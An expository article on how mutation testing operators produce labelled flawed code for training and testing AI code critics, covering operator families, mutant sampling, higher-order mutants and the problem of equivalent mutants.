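# Using mutation testing operators to make flawed code for training and testing AI code critics

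## Mutation testing and the needs of a code critic

Mutation testing is a method for grading software tests. A tool takes a working program, makes one small change to it by a fixed rule (say, replacing a greater-than sign with a less-than sign) and runs the tests on the changed program. If a test fails, the tests can detect that change, but if they all pass, they probably have a gap. Researchers have studied the method since the 1970s. In recent years, some have also used the changed programs as a ready supply of flawed code for training and testing AI models that review code.

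### Tests, mutants and the mutation score

A *fault* is a defect in code that makes it behave differently from its specification, the statement of what the code should do. Programmers look for faults with tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A *test suite* is a collection of tests. The Python function below should return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers.

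```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

It stores the first number as `best`, goes through the rest, and replaces `best` whenever a later number is larger. Suppose a tester takes this function as correct. It is then the *reference program*, the one from which the tool makes its altered copies. A *mutation operator* is a rule that makes one kind of small change to code, and a *mutant* is the program that results from applying the operator at one place. An operator that turns greater-than into less-than has one place to act here, and the fourth line becomes:

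```python
        if n < best:
```

The mutant returns the smallest number in the list. A test that calls the function on `[3, 7, 5]` and expects 7 gets 3 from the mutant, so it *kills* the mutant, meaning that it distinguishes the mutant from the reference program. A test on `[4]` does not kill it, because the loop never runs when the list has only one number. A test on `[2, 2]` does not kill it either, because the comparison is false with either sign. If the suite had only the last two tests, the mutant would be a *surviving mutant*, and a programmer who looked at it would learn that the suite needs a list with two different numbers. Every such list is a *counterexample*, an input on which the two programs behave differently.

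In *Mutation 2000*, Offutt and Untch give three conditions that a test must meet to kill a mutant. The test must reach the mutated statement, running it must put the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state must carry through to the output. The list `[4]` doesn't reach the statement, while `[2, 2]` reaches it but leaves the state correct. With this mutant, a wrong state always shows in the output, but a longer program can overwrite a wrong value before it returns, and then the test passes.

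The *mutation score* of a suite is the number of mutants it kills divided by the number it could kill. The denominator excludes *equivalent mutants*, which no test can kill because they behave like the reference program on every permitted input. Suppose a tool makes ten mutants, one of them equivalent, and the suite kills six. The score is 6/9, or about 0.67. The survey *Mutation Testing* uses a simpler ratio, detected faults over seeded faults, which gives 0.6 here if nobody has excluded the equivalent mutant. To raise the score, a tester studies the surviving mutants, writes tests to kill them, and runs everything again. This also tests the program well, but Offutt and Untch call that a side effect and describe mutation analysis as strictly "a way to measure the quality of the test cases".

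### Where the idea came from

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in 1971, in a student paper at Carnegie Mellon called "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs". In *A Mutation Carol 2*, Lipton (2022) recounts the legend that his professor, Dave Parnas, thought it either a bad idea or a reasonably clever one that did not deserve a doctorate. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which most later work treats as the founding paper, presented the approach to working programmers. Lipton identifies the Yale dissertation of his student Timothy Budd, *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data* (1980), as the first implementation. Industry took little notice for a long time. Offutt and Untch attribute much of this to the computation required, since a tool has to run a vast number of mutants against the tests even for a small piece of software.

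Two hypotheses justify grading tests this way. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is the claim that programmers write code that is correct or only slightly different from correct code. The *coupling effect* is the claim that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) explains how the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect work together. Let P be the program under test and Φ the set of programs close to it. If a competent programmer wrote P, then either P is correct or some program in Φ is. To rule out the alternatives, the tester needs a set of inputs on which P gives the right answers and every program in Φ that isn't equivalent to P gives a different answer from P at least once. Φ can be very large, but the coupling effect would let the tester use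 only a small part of it, the mutants, which are the programs very close to P.

### What a critic is, and why reviewers want one

A *critic* is a model that reads code and judges whether it has a fault, often locating the fault or giving a failing input. Some critics write their findings as prose. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained to attach comments to quoted lines of an answer. Given the mutant above and a one-sentence description of what the function is for, a good critic would call the mutant faulty, point to line 4, and perhaps offer `[3, 7, 5]` as a failing input.

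The demand for critics comes from the amount of code that models now write. In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the shared codebase. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice the load, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The rate of reverted changes stayed flat, so by that measure the lighter review had not let more bad code through.

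Reviewers elsewhere are less optimistic. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Of those who could compare the present with the time before AI wrote code, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Forty-seven per cent said that they now review less thoroughly than they would like more often, and 19% said less often. Forty per cent reported subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but made viewing mail worse for nearly everyone. The team realised this only after checking in the code.

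These are impressions, and counts of actual reviews are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The need to check the code is clearer. A literature review, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that bugs are widespread and that functional bugs are one of the two kinds researchers report most.

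AI review is already common, but it has not solved the problem of volume. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for review. 78% of respondents thought it had improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% thought the opposite, yet those who used it had no less trouble keeping up. There is still room for better critics, but finding faults is only part of the job. 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and examples with a swapped comparison sign teach a model little about those.

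### What the training data must contain

A critic needs to learn from correct code as much as from flawed code. A model trained only on faulty programs could get a perfect training score by flagging everything. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty programs that a critic flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct programs that it flags. A critic that flags everything has a rate of 100% on both, and is useless because its flags don't separate faulty programs from correct ones.

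The correct code should also be written for the same task as the flawed code, in the same style and at a similar length. If the flawed examples were all long programs for hard problems and the correct ones were all short programs for easy problems, a model could get most answers right by judging length instead of looking for faults.

Each program also needs a true label recording whether it has a fault. Such labels can be hard to get for natural faults, those that a person or a model made unintentionally. A person who grades a critic's comments on ordinary code may miss the same fault the critic missed, or be unable to check an obscure complaint. This is one reason McAleese and colleagues preferred code with a known bug. Knowing the fault's location also helps, though one can train without it. The trainer can then reward a critic for pointing to the right line, and so separate a sound judgement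 from a lucky guess.

Natural faults seldom come with all of this. When a model's program fails a test, the failure provides a label but not an otherwise identical correct version, and somebody still has to find the line that caused it.

A mutation tool starts with nearly all the information a critic's training and testing require. The tool makes the change, so the flaw's location is known. The reference program serves as the correct version, and in the running example it differs from the mutant by a single character. A killing test supplies both the label and a counterexample. Nobody has to read the code, and the supply of mutants grows with the amount of working code, which is practically unlimited. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 one-place mutants made from 974 short Python problems. Each mutant fails at least one test that its reference program passes.

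*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark that uses mutants to grade postconditions, which are formal statements of what must hold when a piece of code finishes. It describes mutation by fixed operators as efficient but limited in diversity, and adds mutants written by a language model.

### From grading tests to teaching a reader

Lipton and his colleagues designed mutants to grade tests. Tests run code, so a mutant's usefulness for grading them depends only on its behaviour. A code critic instead reads the program's text, which can differ greatly between programs that behave the same way.

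In the running example, the mutant is a function called `largest` that updates a variable called `best` when it finds something smaller. A reader can spot the clash between the name and the sign without following the loop. Renaming the function `f` and the variable `x` doesn't change any test results, because the expected answers are in the tests. But without a separate description, a reader would see the renamed mutant as a correct function for finding the smallest number. A critic needs a specification, and if names are the only source of it, the critic may learn to check names.

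The designers also didn't require every mutant to look like something a programmer would write. According to Offutt and Untch, some mutants represent likely mistakes, while others exist to force testers to follow good practice, such as trying an input that makes an expression equal zero. This is sensible for grading tests, but a code critic trained on the second kind may be learning from examples of faults that never occur in practice.

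There is also a difference in what killing establishes. Shin and Bae (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods*, write d(t, p, q) = 1 when programs p and q behave differently on test t, and 0 when they do not. A suite T kills every mutant in a set M of mutants of an original program p₀ when

for every m in M there is a t in T with d(t, p₀, m) = 1.

This formula does not include the intended behaviour. Killing a mutant shows only that it differs from the original program, which may itself be wrong. In Shin and Bae's worked example, one test kills a mutant even though the mutant behaves correctly on that test and the original does not. Labelling a mutant "faulty" requires d(t, pₛ, m) = 1, where pₛ is the specified behaviour. The two conditions agree on a test when the original is correct on that test, so the reliability of labels from killed mutants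 depends on the correctness of the original.

The two founding hypotheses also do not automatically apply to code critics. According to the coupling effect, a set of tests that exposes simple faults also exposes most complex ones. The claim that a model which has learned to recognise simple faults will also recognise complex ones needs its own evidence. The competent programmer hypothesis describes people who understood their task and nearly got it right, but a language model's failed attempt may be nowhere near a correct program. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) provides some evidence that this difference matters. A signal inside a language model that the researchers had fitted to separate solutions from their mutated copies did poorly at judging independent attempts at the same kind of problem.

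## Generating mutants from working code

To make mutants for a critic, a trainer needs a working program and a test suite it passes. A tool parses the program, finds the places where its operators apply, makes one edit and runs the tests on the result. Most of this procedure is the same as in mutation testing, but some details strongly affect a model that reads the code, even though they don't affect the tests.

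### From a program to a tested mutant

The tool first parses the source into a *syntax tree*, a data structure in which each node stands for one piece of the program, such as a loop, a comparison or a constant. With the tree, it can distinguish the greater-than sign in `n > best` from one inside a comment, which a plain find-and-replace would also change. This Python code makes the less-than mutant of `largest`:

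```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse(source)    # source holds the text of largest
places = [node for node in ast.walk(tree)
          if isinstance(node, ast.Compare)
          and isinstance(node.ops[0], ast.Gt)]
places[0].ops[0] = ast.Lt()
mutant = ast.unparse(tree)
```

The list `places` collects every comparison that uses greater-than, and here there is only one. In a longer program, the tool would return to the original tree after each edit so that each mutant has only one change. In the Python tool Cosmic Ray, according to its documentation page *cosmic_ray.operators package*, each operator likewise has one function that lists the positions it can change and another that makes the change. A position that allows several changes appears in the list once for each change.

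Some places in the code fit a mutation operator's pattern but make poor mutants. In Python, for example, the plus sign also joins strings, so if `first` and `last` are strings, changing `first + last` to `first - last` raises an error as soon as the line runs. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) points out that swapping a string for a number can help to test a compiler, which ought to reject the result, but makes little sense for testing a program's logic. Such mutants are also of little use for a critic, because an ordinary type checker already finds these errors.

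mutmut, a widely used mutation tool for Python, can therefore pass its mutants through a type checker and drop the ones that fail. One of its rules replaces an assigned value with `None`. If the signature of `largest` declared a list of integers, the filter would remove the mutant that assigns `None` to `best` inside the loop. The filter has a cost, since its documentation warns that it also hides some valid mutants, particularly where the checker misjudges the type of a class property. Programmers also store `None` by accident in code without type declarations, so a critic meant for such code should probably see a few examples.

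By default, mutmut changes only functions that the tests call, and it has an option to change only the lines they run. A mutant on a line that no test runs will always survive, so there is no failing test to label it as faulty.

`ast.unparse` turns the mutated tree back into text but discards comments and the original layout. This doesn't affect test results, so printing is the first step where mutants for a critic need different handling from mutants for a test suite. If the reference programs kept their comments and the mutants lost theirs, a critic could separate the two perfectly without reading any code. The trainer can avoid this by printing the reference program through the same function, or by making the edit in the original text and leaving every other character unchanged.

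The printed mutant must also compile. Python requires at least one statement in every block, so a tool that deletes `best = n` has to put the empty statement `pass` in its place.

PIT, a mutation tool for Java, edits bytecode, the compiled form of the program, rather than printing mutated source code. This is faster, but according to PIT's documentation, some of the edits are hard to describe as changes to the source. That is a minor inconvenience when grading tests, but a critic needs source text, so anyone who wants to train one with PIT's operators has to apply them another way. *POSTCONDBENCH* uses its own version of PIT's default operators for its Java methods.

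Next, the tool runs the tests on the mutant and keeps it if a test that passed on the reference program now fails. The test run needs a time limit because changing a `break` into a `continue` can make a loop run forever. To set its default limit, mutmut adds one second to the duration of the original tests and multiplies the sum by fifteen.

Some projects also remove mutants that fail too easily. *POSTCONDBENCH* excludes those that throw exceptions in normal use. For *VeriContest*, a benchmark of Rust programs with machine-checked proofs, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for flawed variants and kept only those that passed some but not all of the tests. The same rule could be useful for training critics, since a mutant that fails every test often has a gross fault.

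Finally, the tool removes duplicates. Two operators can produce the same text, and the documentation of Racket's *Pre-defined mutators* warns against using two of them together for this reason. Duplicates are especially harmful if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, because a critic can then recognise the mutant from memory. A second mutant with different text but the same behaviour adds nothing for a test suite, but it gives a critic a different line of code to read. For example, changing `n > best` to `n < best` or to `n <= best` gives a function that returns the smallest number either way.

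### The main operator families

Tools name and divide their operators differently, but most of the simple ones belong to seven families.

| Family | Original code | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `price + tax` | `price - tax` |
| Relational | `age >= 18` | `age > 18` |
| Logical | `paid and shipped` | `paid or shipped` |
| Constant | `retries = 3` | `retries = 4` |
| Variable | `width * height` | `width * width` |
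| Statement deletion | `count = count + 1` | (nothing) |
| Return value | `return total` | `return 0` |

Deletion can remove just part of a statement. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) describes the usual practice of deleting parts of an expression, so that `a + b` becomes `a` or `b`, and cites experiments in which deletion was effective for the number of mutants it produced, few of which were equivalent. muJava, a tool for Java, gained separate operators for deleting statements, variables, constants and operators in 2013.

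The families produce mutants of `largest` that vary widely in difficulty. The table shows what eight of these mutants return for two lists whose largest number is 3.

| Change to `largest` | `[1, 3, 2]` | `[3, 1, 2]` | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n > best` to `n < best` | 1 | 1 | returns the smallest number |
| `n > best` to `n >= best` | 3 | 3 | no change on integers |
| `n > best` to `n == best` | 1 | 3 | returns the first number |
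| `numbers[1:]` to `numbers[2:]` | 2 | 3 | skips the second number |
| `numbers[0]` to `numbers[1]` | 3 | 2 | ignores the first number, crashes on a list of one |
| `best = n` to `pass` | 1 | 3 | returns the first number |
| `return best` to `return n` | 2 | 2 | returns the last number, crashes on a list of one |
| `return best` to `return 0` | 0 | 0 | always returns 0 |

The less-than mutant is obvious, and almost any test exposes it. The mutant that starts the slice at 2 is subtler. It skips the second number, so it fails only when that number is the largest, as in `[1, 3, 2]` but not `[3, 1, 2]`. The changed line doesn't look wrong by itself. A critic has to work out that `best` already holds the first number, so the loop should start with the second.

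With greater-or-equal, the function also replaces `best` when a number equals it. This doesn't change the result for integers, so the mutant is equivalent.

### How many operators are enough

Applying every operator everywhere produces many mutants. Mothra, a system for Fortran, had 22 operators and made 44 mutants from a function of a few lines that returns the smaller of two numbers. Researchers therefore looked for a small set of operators that could replace the full set.

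*An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators* (Offutt, Lee and colleagues, 1996) gives the best-known answer. Eleven of Mothra's operators replace an operand (a variable, constant or array element) with another from the same program, five modify expressions, and six modify whole statements. If a program refers to V different variables and constants in R places, operand operators can put nearly any of them in each place, so the number of operand mutants grows roughly as V × R. The number of expression mutants grows only with R, and the number of statement mutants grows with the number of lines.

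Offutt and colleagues took ten Fortran programs of 10 to 48 statements. For each program, they built five test suites that killed every non-equivalent mutant from a reduced set of operators, then ran those suites on the mutants from all 22 operators. One reduced set kept only the five expression operators, which replace arithmetic, relational and logical operators, insert absolute values, and insert unary operators such as a minus sign. This set produced 78% fewer mutants, but its test suites still had an average mutation score of 99.5%, and no program scored below 98.5%. Test suites built from the other 17 operators averaged 97.3%, with a low of 81% on a program that finds the median of three integers and consists mostly of branches.

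Other researchers arrived at different numbers of operators. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) cites one study in which 2 of 22 operators were enough, another that needed 28 of 108, and work suggesting that no subset suits all programs. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* calls the five-operator set the most popular, and cites later evidence that it is weaker than a fuller set but still a good trade-off.

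In all this work, a few operators are "sufficient" if tests that kill their mutants also kill nearly all the mutants from the other operators. The five expression operators never put the wrong variable into a formula or leave out a statement. Tests can still catch those faults because they check only the output. But a critic trained on mutants from these five operators would never have seen a program with a missing statement, and the experiment gives no reason to think it would recognise one. Someone training a critic has better reason to choose operators for the variety of faults they produce, and can limit the number of mutants by sampling.

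The defaults in current tools reflect the needs of testers. PIT applies eleven operators by default. They shift comparison boundaries, negate comparisons, swap arithmetic operators, reverse increments, drop minus signs, remove calls to methods that return nothing, and replace return values in five ways. None replaces one variable with another. According to PIT's documentation, the operators are largely designed to produce mutants that are not too easy to detect and are rarely equivalent to the original code.

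In a Java version of `largest`, these defaults would replace greater-than with greater-or-equal in one mutant and with less-or-equal in another. The less-than mutant requires an optional operator that tries all five alternative comparisons. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) criticised the tool's set of operators at that time as too restrictive and argued that each comparison needs three replacements.

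The mutations listed in mutmut's documentation include adding 1 to integers, changing less-than to less-or-equal, and swapping `break` with `continue`. Its stated aim is for mutations to be "as subtle as possible", which suits training and testing a critic. The integer rule yields two of the mutants in the table above, including the one that skips the second number. For Major, another Java tool, *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) found no guidance on which operators to use in practice.

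### Sampling the mutants

A random sample of all the mutants will be lopsided. In the experiment by Offutt and colleagues, two of the ten programs supplied 60% of the mutants, while the one that finds the median of three integers supplied less than 2%. The operand operators produced 72% of the mutants. Most of a critic's training examples would therefore come from the same two programs, and most would contain a swapped variable or constant.

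Drawing a fixed number of mutants per program stops a few programs with many variables from dominating the sample and limits how much a critic can gain by memorising them. *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection at Class-Level in Projects with Non-Adequate Test Suites* (2016) addresses a similar concern in mutation testing. Earlier studies had judged random samples of mutants by the mutation score of a whole project, so this study checked how well the samples represented each class within the project.

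Sampling by place spreads the edits over different lines. A single comparison allows five relational replacements, while a call may allow only deletion. If the tool kept every mutant, the critic could learn to flag all comparisons, including correct ones. Sampling by operator keeps rare kinds of change from being crowded out, but it gives every kind equal weight, which is arbitrary because programmers make some mistakes more often than others. The raw counts are no better a guide, because they reflect how many ways the tool can edit a part of a program, which has little to do with how often people get that part wrong.

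A tool can easily combine these methods by picking a program, then an operator that applies to it, then a place to apply it. It should count mutants toward its quotas after running the tests, because operators differ in how many of their mutants survive, and removing the survivors can make an even sample uneven.

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes a more selective method used at Google. To change a comparison inside an `if` condition, the system searches millions of earlier mutants for those made in similar parts of other syntax trees. It first tries the operators whose mutants most often survived the tests and whose results developers found useful. This works for Google because its developers want to see surviving mutants in code review, but a trainer who labels mutants by failing tests would have to discard them. The use of context is still worth borrowing, since the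 same operator can give a trivial mutant in one place and an interesting one in another.

### One change or several

All the mutants so far contain one change. A *higher-order mutant* has two or more. A tool can make one by applying a second operator to an existing mutant, or by choosing two places that don't overlap and editing both. If it edits the text directly, it should start with the later place, so that the first edit doesn't shift the position of the second.

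Combining changes often makes a fault more glaring, but it can also hide one. Mutatest, a Python tool, has rules that change which end of a list an index counts from and that swap the bounds of a slice. In `largest`, they can produce these two edits:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[-1]
    for n in numbers[:1]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

With the first edit alone, `best` starts as the last number and the function ignores the first, so `[7, 3, 5]` gives 5. With the second edit alone, the loop checks only the first number, so `[3, 5, 7]` gives 3. With both edits, the function returns the larger of the first and last numbers, which is correct for both of those lists and for every list of one or two numbers. It fails only when a number between them is larger than both, as in `[3, 7, 5]`.

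In *Constructing Subtle Faults Using Higher Order Mutation Testing* (2008), Yue Jia and Mark Harman introduced the term *subsuming* for a higher-order mutant that is harder to kill than the single mutants it combines. They proposed searching for such mutants with methods such as genetic algorithms, because there are too many combinations to try them all. The largest program by statement count in the Fortran experiment had 2,765 single mutants, which make about 3.8 million pairs.

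Higher-order mutants, which combine several edits, can expose a critic to subtle faults that no single edit produces. They may also be closer to what a language model writes when it misunderstands a task. However, their labels are less exact. When a test fails on a mutant with one edit, that edit caused the failure. With two edits, the tool has to run each one separately to find its effect, and the edits may still behave differently together. The first edit in the example is a fault on its own, but if the slice also starts at 0, the function compares the last number with every number in the list and is correct again. Single mutants are therefore the simpler starting point, and higher-order mutants are a useful addition once the tool can check the combined program.

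### Rule-based faults in whole repositories

*SWE-Hub* (2026), a system from Baidu's Qianfan team, applies this procedure to repositories, the full sets of files in software projects. It is meant to make repair tasks for coding agents, but its output contains most of what a critic's trainer needs. The relevant component, SWE-Scale, builds on an earlier system, SWE-smith.

SWE-Scale parses code with tree-sitter, a library that handles many programming languages, and keeps the patterns for each language in a configuration file. It first records the structure of every function and class, including whether it contains loops or binary operators. To introduce a fault, it finds a suitable node in the tree and checks the record to confirm that the function meets the mutation rule's conditions. It then edits the file at the node's exact position, which leaves the rest of the file, including comments,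 unchanged.

It has thirteen kinds of rule-based modifier. Five of them work on expressions: they replace an operator with a related one, invert a comparison, swap two operands, shorten `a + b` to `a`, or change an integer by 1. Two change the order of execution by swapping the branches of a conditional or shuffling statements. Three remove structure, such as a loop, an assignment or the error handling around a block. The last three drop a base class, reorder the members of a class or delete a method.

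The larger edits produce faults that the five expression operators cannot, such as missing error handling, but their effects are less predictable. Reordering the methods of a Python class usually doesn't change the program's behavior, while deleting a method crashes any code that calls it.

The tests then decide which edits to keep. SWE-Scale runs each candidate in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the project and its software, so one edit cannot contaminate another. Let R(∅)[t] be the result of test t on the original code and R(P)[t] its result after edit P. The system accepts P if there is at least one test t with

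R(∅)[t] = pass and R(P)[t] = fail.

SWE-Hub stores the edit, the fix, the tests that now fail and the tests that still pass. A trainer could use this record to find the fault's location, the correct version and the evidence for the label. *SWE-Hub* does not report how many candidates pass its filter, though SWE-smith kept 40.2% of the candidates it made with rules.

The Baidu team acknowledges that the filter doesn't ensure quality. A flipped comparison passes it easily but teaches a learner little. The failures also tend to appear close to the edit, whereas a fault in a real system may show up several modules away. To create faults of that kind, *SWE-Hub* uses a separate language-model agent that rewrites larger blocks of code.

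The same filter also favours faults that the project's tests already catch, so it may discard the subtlest ones. To remedy this, the team proposes writing a new test for each plausible fault that survives. The test would pass on the original code and fail on the edited version.

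## Equivalent mutants and wrong labels

A new test can catch a surviving mutant only if the mutant has a fault, because no valid test can fail on an equivalent one. Researchers have tried for more than four decades to tell equivalent mutants from faulty survivors, mainly to save testers' time. For someone training a critic, the concern is instead that an equivalent mutant labelled "faulty" puts a wrong answer in the training data.

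### Equivalence depends on the permitted inputs

Let D be the set of permitted inputs, p the reference program and m a mutant. The mutant is equivalent when

m(x) = p(x) for every x in D.

If p is correct, one input x in D with m(x) ≠ p(x) is a counterexample and shows that m is faulty. D comes from the specification, and the code often gives no sign of it. Take a function that reports whether a shop has an item in stock:

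```python
def in_stock(count):
    return count > 0
```

A relational mutation operator can change `count > 0` to `count != 0`. The two versions differ only when `count` is negative. If `count` is the number of items on a shelf, it can't be negative, so the mutant is equivalent. But if the shop records unfilled orders as negative stock, the mutant is faulty because it reports an item with a count of −2 as available.

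In the shop that only counts shelves, the mutant differs from the reference program only on inputs that the specification excludes. Programmers sometimes test such inputs anyway, and a test that calls `in_stock(-2)` would kill this correct mutant and cause it to be labelled faulty. A trainer therefore has to check that the killing tests use permitted inputs. The critic also needs to see the input restrictions, since it can't tell from the code which shop the program is for.

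Equivalence also depends on what counts as behaviour. In `largest`, the running example, a constant operator can change `numbers[1:]` to `numbers[0:]`. The loop then compares the first number with itself, which adds a step but never changes the result. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) calls a Java mutant equivalent if no test can distinguish it from the original program using only data from the program's public and package-level interface. The definition excludes tests that measure running time, so the slower loop would be equivalent.

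*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) uses a looser standard. It describes ACH, a system that uses a language model to write mutants that simulate privacy faults, then tests to kill them. When Meta's engineers checked mutants by hand, they counted one as non-equivalent if it changed the program's local state, even if the change never reached an output. An extra pass through a loop could qualify. This standard saved the engineers a lot of work and was enough for their unit tests, but using it to label code for a critic would mark some correct programs as faulty.

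### Why no algorithm decides equivalence

Checking every input is rarely possible. A list of just two 64-bit integers can take 2¹²⁸ values. A tool can often reason about many inputs at once, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every mutant, whether it is equivalent to the original program. The classic reference for this is Budd and Angluin (1982), *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing*.

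A small construction shows the difficulty. Take any program Q that needs no input, and put it inside this function:

```python
def finished(n):
    if halts_within(Q, n):
        return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose a reference program takes n and returns 1 if `halts_within(Q, n)` is true and 0 otherwise. The helper runs a program Q for n steps and checks whether it has stopped. A constant operator changes the 1 to 0, so the mutant returns 0 for every n. If Q stops after 5,000 steps, the two programs return different values at n = 5,000. If Q never stops, the reference program also returns 0 for every n, so the mutant is equivalent. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all mutants would therefore decide whether any program Q ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

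A single counterexample proves a mutant faulty. When the inputs are unlimited, tests can't cover them all, so showing that a mutant is equivalent to the original takes a proof about the code. Tools can find such proofs for only some mutants.

### How common equivalent mutants are

Kushigian and colleagues inspected 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand. They estimated that 1.8% to 5.2% of all mutants were equivalent, depending on the project, with a median of 2.97%. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites higher estimates, from 4% to 39%.

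The choice of operators explains part of the spread. The Fortran experiment by Offutt and colleagues used five expression operators, one of which inserts absolute values. This produces an equivalent mutant wherever the expression can't be negative. Kushigian and colleagues note that modern tools leave this operator out.

The share is much larger among survivors, because the tests remove only faulty mutants. If 5% of mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80% of the total, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. In the hand-checked Java sample, 192 of the 1,289 survivors on lines that the tests ran (15%) were equivalent, and individual projects ranged from 8% to 24%. *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2010) found that about 45% of undetected mutants were equivalent, using a sample of 140 mutations from seven Java programs. In a very small check, *The Impact of Equivalent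 Mutants* (Grün, Schuler and Zeller, 2009) found that 8 of 20 mutants of a query engine were equivalent.

These figures come from different tools and test suites, so a trainer can't assume a single rate. A better test suite also raises the share of equivalent mutants among the survivors, because it kills more of the faulty mutants and leaves the equivalent ones.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, call the proportion of equivalent mutants typically negligible in practice and leave them in the denominator of the mutation score. If 3% of all mutants are equivalent, this lowers the score by at most three points, which is tolerable when comparing test suites. But the measured share of equivalent mutants among survivors ranges from 15% to 45%, which is too high to ignore when labelling survivors.

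Judging by hand whether mutants are equivalent is slow. Both studies from Zeller's group report about 15 minutes per mutant. Kushigian and colleagues averaged 5 minutes, but one mutant took over an hour and the whole job took more than 160 hours. At those speeds, judging 10,000 surviving mutants would take an expert between 830 and 2,500 hours.

Human labels can also be wrong. In the Java study, one person judged all the mutants from a given project and raised the uncertain ones, about 2% of the sample, for discussion. This procedure would miss mistakes that the person was confident about.

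### What compilers and static analysis can prove

The easiest way to prove that a mutant is equivalent is to compile it and the reference program with optimisations switched on, then compare the compiled code. If the two are identical, the programs behave identically. For example, an optimiser deletes an assignment to a variable that the program never reads, so a mutant that changes the assigned value compiles to the same code as the original.

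Papadakis and colleagues introduced this method, Trivial Compiler Equivalence, for C programs, and Kintis and colleagues extended it to Java. According to Kushigian and colleagues, it identified 7.4% of all the C mutants and 5.7% of all the Java mutants as equivalent. These percentages depend heavily on the operators. The Java experiment used an operator that inserts increments and decrements and produces very many equivalent mutants.

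Kushigian and colleagues then tried the method on 1.19 million mutants from 19 Java projects, made with a different tool. They estimate that it found only 3.3% of the equivalent mutants with the standard compiler and 5.1% with an added optimiser. Their technique, Equivalent Mutant Suppression, found about 29% in a tiny fraction of the 2,938 hours that compiler comparison needed. It runs ten targeted checks that use value ranges, common patterns in Java's `equals` methods, and guarantees from the standard library. For example, the size of a list is never negative, so `size > 0` and `size != 0` always agree.

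These tools still miss about 70% of the equivalent mutants, so they can't clean a set of surviving mutants by themselves. They are more useful for confirming that particular mutants are correct.

### Language models as equivalence judges

A language model can predict whether any mutant is equivalent, including mutants that no tool can prove equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far and extends the Java experiments of Tian and colleagues to C. The team took 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs from a public benchmark, each containing an original method and a mutant. They removed all comments, trained on half the pairs and tested on the other half.

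They tested 13 models or model families in several ways. For prompting, they showed a model both versions, sometimes after three worked examples, and asked whether the two were semantically equal, allowing only "yes" or "no". For code embedding, a model turned each version into a list of numbers, and a small classifier compared the two lists. They trained either the classifier alone or the model along with it, which is called fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned some models to answer the written question.

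The scores below are macro-averaged F1. F1 combines precision (the share of mutants given a label that are labeled correctly) with recall (the share of mutants that should get the label and do). Macro-averaging takes the mean of the F1 scores for equivalent and faulty mutants, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The first row is calculated from the class sizes, for comparison.

| Method | Java | C |
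|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Best compiler comparison | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| Best older machine-learning classifier | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 86.6% | 91.6% |

Shu and colleagues scored the compilers strictly, counting every pair that failed to compile as a mistake. When they assigned those pairs at random instead, the C score rose to 47.2%.

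The best fine-tuned models were UniXCoder for Java, which has only 110 million parameters, and CodeT5+ for C. The counts below are reconstructed from their precision, recall and F1 scores. UniXCoder identified about 160 of the 249 equivalent Java mutants in the test set and misclassified 9 of the 1,401 faulty ones as equivalent. Using it to clean labels would discard very few faults but leave more than a third of the equivalent mutants labelled as faulty. CodeT5+ identified 438 of the 453 equivalent C mutants and misclassified 11 of the 91 faulty ones.

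By the same calculation, GPT-4 recognised about 9% of the equivalent mutants in Java and 5% in C. It classified nearly all the remaining mutants, equivalent or not, as behaving differently from the original code, so it is of little use for finding equivalent mutants.

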